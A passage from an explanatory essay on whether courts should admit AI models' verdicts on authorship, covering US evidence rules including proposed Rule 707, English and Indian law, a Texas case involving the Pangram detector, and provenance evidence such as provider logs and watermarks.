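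ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* reports a small test by a lawyer named Antony Haynes, who gave ChatGPT seven 500-word excerpts that he had written before the pandemic. ChatGPT put the chance that AI had written them at 30 percent or more for every excerpt, and at 60 to 80 percent for one. Seven texts by one person are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that a rating of "at least 30 percent" from that version of ChatGPT would be no reason to suspect Haynes of using AI.

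### Relevance and reliability in American courts

Evidence in a US federal court must first be relevant, meaning that it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Almost any answer with a likelihood ratio other than 1 could meet this requirement. Expert evidence must also meet Rule 702. The party offering it must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, it is based on sufficient facts, the methods are reliable, and the expert applied them reliably. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for checking this. They can consider whether anyone has tested the method, its error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it.

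These requirements apply when an expert relies on a chatbot. In the Saratoga County case, the court held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that the evidence must pass the test for expert reliability. A federal court in New York was more lenient about an engineer's use of ChatGPT, according to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*. The engineer had already finished his report from his own experience and used ChatGPT only to confirm it. The same reasoning might help a linguist who studied an essay before asking Claude about it. But if the linguist's opinion came from Claude, the court would have to examine how reliable Claude is.

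The rules are much less clear when no expert is involved. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT "concluded" that the defendant was guilty. The same gap would let a lecturer testify that ChatGPT claimed to have written a student's essay. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Bellin would close this gap by extending the definition of hearsay, which covers statements by people, to include statements by AI. Courts would then exclude such statements unless an exception applied.

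This is the strongest current version of the witness view, and it would work well in the lecturer's case because a judge could exclude the retold answer without studying error rates. But the usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for questioning, and questioning a model reveals little. In 2017, Roth opposed a broad exclusion rule for machines, partly because it would also exclude evidence from accurate ones.

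### Proposed Rule 707

The committee of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal evidence rules took the instrument view. An early draft of its Rule 707, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except for the output of basic scientific instruments. Many commenters on the published proposal thought "machine-generated" was too broad.

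Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the revised text of May 2026. It covers "a product of artificial intelligence" that a party offers without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party must show that the evidence

- will help the judge or jury
- has a basis in sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
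- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Ordinarily the party offering the output would need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies showing a low error rate. The party would also have to warn the other side in advance.

The draft's explanatory note fits authorship disputes closely. Under the note, courts should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. Courts should also usually exclude a process nobody can explain, and nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches a verdict. But an expert can overcome this objection by describing how developers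 trained the system and proving that its error rate is low.

Under this draft, the lecturer's account of what ChatGPT said would almost certainly be excluded. A verdict from Gemini 4 Carbon on an English essay might be admitted if an expert presented it along with the very low false positive rate that Desai and colleagues measured. The opponent could fairly reply that one of those researchers works for Google DeepMind and that the disputed essay is unlike the texts they tested.

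Rule 707 has no legal force and may never have any. The committee decided in May 2026 not to recommend it yet, and Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it also took no action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The drafters scheduled an October symposium to ask experts whether courts need the rule, and that autumn Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The higher committee next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*.

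People who follow the issue disagree about whether the evidence rules have a gap. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports the Justice Department's position that Rule 702 already covers AI-generated evidence. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness told the drafters that a search of case law up to January 2026 had found no attempt to offer conclusions from generative AI without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association responded that AI evidence without expert testimony is already a problem, especially in criminal cases. The two groups' claim is compatible with the search result, because "AI evidence" also includes tools such as facial recognition, and because case law leaves out much of what happens in trials and plea bargains.

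The same committee has drafted a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), which it is also holding back. It would apply when one side claims that generative AI fabricated a piece of evidence, including text. That side would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. A lawyer might offer a chatbot's verdict on a letter or diary as the initial evidence. But even a correct verdict that AI wrote a letter could fail to show fabrication, because a letter that its signer drafted with ChatGPT is still a genuine letter from that person.

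### England and India

Roth explains that under England's Criminal Justice Act 2003, a machine's statement based on information from a person is inadmissible in a criminal case without proof that the information was accurate. If a police officer pasted a threatening letter into Claude and asked whether AI had written it, the prosecution might have to prove that the officer pasted the right text and described it correctly. This requirement would catch a mistyped or doctored letter, but it would not reveal whether the model had misjudged an accurate copy. Roth adds that English law otherwise presumed computers to be working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

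The British government has since published a paper on software-generated evidence. Shilun Zhou, a doctoral researcher, responded by examining how the 2003 Act's hearsay rule applies to chatbots, according to HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026). Zhou calls chatbots' answers "chatbot-generated opinion" and uses "chatbot testimony" only as a metaphor. "Opinion" is the better word for a judgment about authorship, because courts usually want to know what qualifies someone to give an opinion.

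An Indian court refused to admit ChatGPT's answers in a trademark dispute. Lin and June-Graber quote the court's view that the tool could serve at most for "a preliminary understanding" and that its accuracy was "still in the grey area". The court attributed this to the present state of the technology, so better evidence about newer models could justify a different ruling under the same reasoning.

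### Pangram in a Texas courtroom

*The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys* (Koebler, 2026) describes filings in a voter fraud case against Khalwinder Bhengura in the Northern District of Texas. The court had recently begun to require lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI, and some of the defense's briefs did so. Government lawyers ran several defense filings through Pangram and attached the results to an argument that the court received in November 2026. They called the case "defense by ChatGPT" and wrote that they had been trying to limit the effort they put into answering such motions.

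Pangram labeled some, but not all, of the text in the briefs as AI-written. The government lawyers argued that most of the remaining text was quotations from case law and the record, and that the defense team had therefore written almost nothing of substance. Mario Herrera, a defense lawyer, responded that "defense by ChatGPT" was a label and "not a factual statement". According to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026), he said that he and his colleague Nicole Knox had turned to AI under time pressure after Knox had a medical emergency.

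The judge, Mark Pittman, rebuked the defense for meritless arguments "so clearly generated by artificial intelligence". The remarks Koebler quotes don't mention Pangram, so they don't show whether its results influenced him. He had the lawyers' disclosures and his own reading of the briefs. A judge's impression that AI wrote something has no measured error rate either, but the disclosures supported it here.

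The defense had partly admitted using AI, so Pangram's results could add little on that question. They were more relevant to how much of the text AI had written. They had no bearing on whether the arguments were good, which the court could decide only by reading them. If the government had offered the results to a jury at trial, rather than as an exhibit to a motion, its own position on Rule 702 would have required it to prove that Pangram works on legal briefs.

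Either side could easily have run Pangram on briefs that Bhengura's three lawyers wrote before ChatGPT came out. The judge noted that the lawyers had decades of practice between them, so they must have written many. If Pangram flagged many of those older briefs, its verdicts on the new ones would be worth little, and if it flagged none, the government's argument would be stronger. The quotations in the new briefs were a partial check, since Pangram apparently labeled much of that older human text correctly. But the quotations came from judges and other people, so they don't show how Pangram handles these lawyers' own prose.

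### Conditions for limited use

If a court treats a model as an instrument, the case for hearing its verdict rests on five premises:

1. Someone has measured how often this version of the model gives each answer for AI texts and for human texts.
2. The disputed text is like the texts in that test.
3. The examiner uses the neutral prompt from the test, word for word.
4. The examiner keeps and discloses a complete log of runs.
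5. The other side can repeat the test.

If all of these hold, an expert can tell the court how much more likely the model is to give that verdict for an AI-written text than for a human-written one. The court can then weigh the verdict with the other evidence.

Critics usually object that measured error rates come from easy cases. Roth notes that DNA software passes validation studies under ideal conditions, but laboratories use it on damaged and mixed samples that people can't interpret. Disputed essays may likewise be harder to judge than a random sample, because people dispute the ones with ambiguous signs. Error rates also go out of date, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's did within a month. By the time a case reaches trial, the company may have retired the version behind the accusation, and an expert would then have to test a current version on the disputed text and report that result instead.

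Whether a disputed text is like the tested ones is partly a matter of opinion. One answer is to collect comparable human texts, such as earlier essays from the same course, and run them too. The number needed depends on how strong a claim the expert wants to make. If a detector catches 92 percent of AI texts and flags none of $N$ comparable human ones, the usual 95 percent bound on its false positive rate is about $3/N$, so

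$$\text{likelihood ratio}\ \ge\ \frac{0.92}{3/N}\approx 0.31\,N$$

With 300 old essays, the expert can claim a ratio of at least 92. To claim 1,000, the expert would need more than 3,200 essays, which few courses have. The expert also can't tell from these essays whether the person on trial disguised AI text. Above the Law quotes a study in which more than 96 percent of AI-labeled rewrites got past both Pangram and GPTZero after "humanizing", or rewriting to make AI text seem human. This result undermines a "human" verdict much more than an "AI" verdict.

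A fixed prompt prevents the parties from choosing the wording that suits them. But no wording is perfectly neutral, and an ordinary chat product adds a system prompt that the user can't see and the company can change. The examiner can avoid much of this problem by using the programming interface with the exact prompt and settings from the published test. A slight bias in the prompt then does little harm, because it was also present when the researchers measured the error rates.

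Nobody can prove that a log of runs is complete, since someone who got unwelcome answers on a private account can leave them out. Roth compares this to a party that photographs an accident from many angles and shows the court only the best picture. She suggests that parties should have to disclose all prior runs of a machine, though she notes that at least two courts have refused to treat computer output as a "statement" under the law that requires disclosure of a witness's earlier statements. A court could instead appoint a neutral examiner and fix the number of runs in advance. Earlier private runs would then matter less, since the official result wouldn't depend on them.

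The test is easy to repeat while the model is available, but repeating it may be impossible afterwards. Claude, GPT and Gemini have closed weights, so neither side can keep a copy, and only the developer could rerun a retired version. Either side could keep an exact copy of an open-weight model, but the best of those was much less accurate than Claude Fable 5.2 in the large 2026 test. A court may therefore have to choose between a more accurate test and one that the parties can still repeat during an appeal. Both sides should at least run the test while the model exists. Repeating it would expose a false report or a lucky run, but not an error that the model makes about this text every time.

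When a model is asked "Did you write this?", the argument fails at its first premise. Older models did poorly at recognizing their own writing, and there seems to be no published error rate for the strongest models of late 2026. A court therefore has no basis for giving the answer any particular weight and should exclude it. When the question is "Did an AI write this?", the premises can be met if the text is a fairly long piece of ordinary English prose and the examiner uses one of the best models. The expert should then report the ratio and the alternative it assumes, but shouldn't tell the court that the student cheated.

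### Drafts, edit histories, logs and watermarks

Even a verdict that meets all these conditions is inferred from the finished text. A provenance record is made while the text is being written, so it can distinguish two identical texts with different histories.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and edit history | How the text grew, and when | A person can type out a chatbot's answer by hand, and honest writers may have saved nothing |
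| Provider's log | What an account asked for and received | It covers one company, and someone else may have used the account |
| Watermark | That a particular system produced the words | Rewriting can remove it, and many texts never had one |
| Model's verdict | What the finished text resembles | Its error rate may not apply to this text, prompt or version |

A provider's log is usually the strongest of these, but what it proves depends on where the text first appears. If an 800-word essay appears word for word in a ChatGPT conversation, coincidence is not a realistic explanation. If the essay first appears in ChatGPT's reply, ChatGPT produced those words, although it may have been rewriting the student's draft. If it first appears in the student's message, the student may have written it and asked for comments. A model's verdict on the essay alone can't distinguish these cases. With a log,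 the court can also question someone, such as an employee who can explain how the company stores conversations and how long it keeps them.

Edit histories are weaker because the writer controls them. They are more convincing when someone else saw the work in progress. ABA Journal describes a law student whose school accused her of using AI for an appellate brief. She had worked on it for eight weeks and had extensive documentation and her instructor's feedback, and the school dismissed the case. To fake that record, she would have had to plan the deception from the start and keep it up with her instructor.

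A positive result from a watermark detector can be very strong evidence if the company has measured how rarely the detector finds the mark in unmarked text. That makes the result an instrument reading too, but of a signal the company put there on purpose. A missing watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text, because the writer may have used another company's model or paraphrased the model's output.

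Courts can often order people and companies to produce records such as logs and drafts, which a lecturer or a magazine can't do. The University at Buffalo, which lacks that power, still requires its instructors to have evidence beyond detection software before it finds a student responsible. A court has even less reason to settle for a model's verdict when a log or a draft may exist. Sometimes neither exists, as with an anonymous letter. A well-tested model could then provide useful evidence that AI wrote the letter, but the police would still have to find out who sent it.
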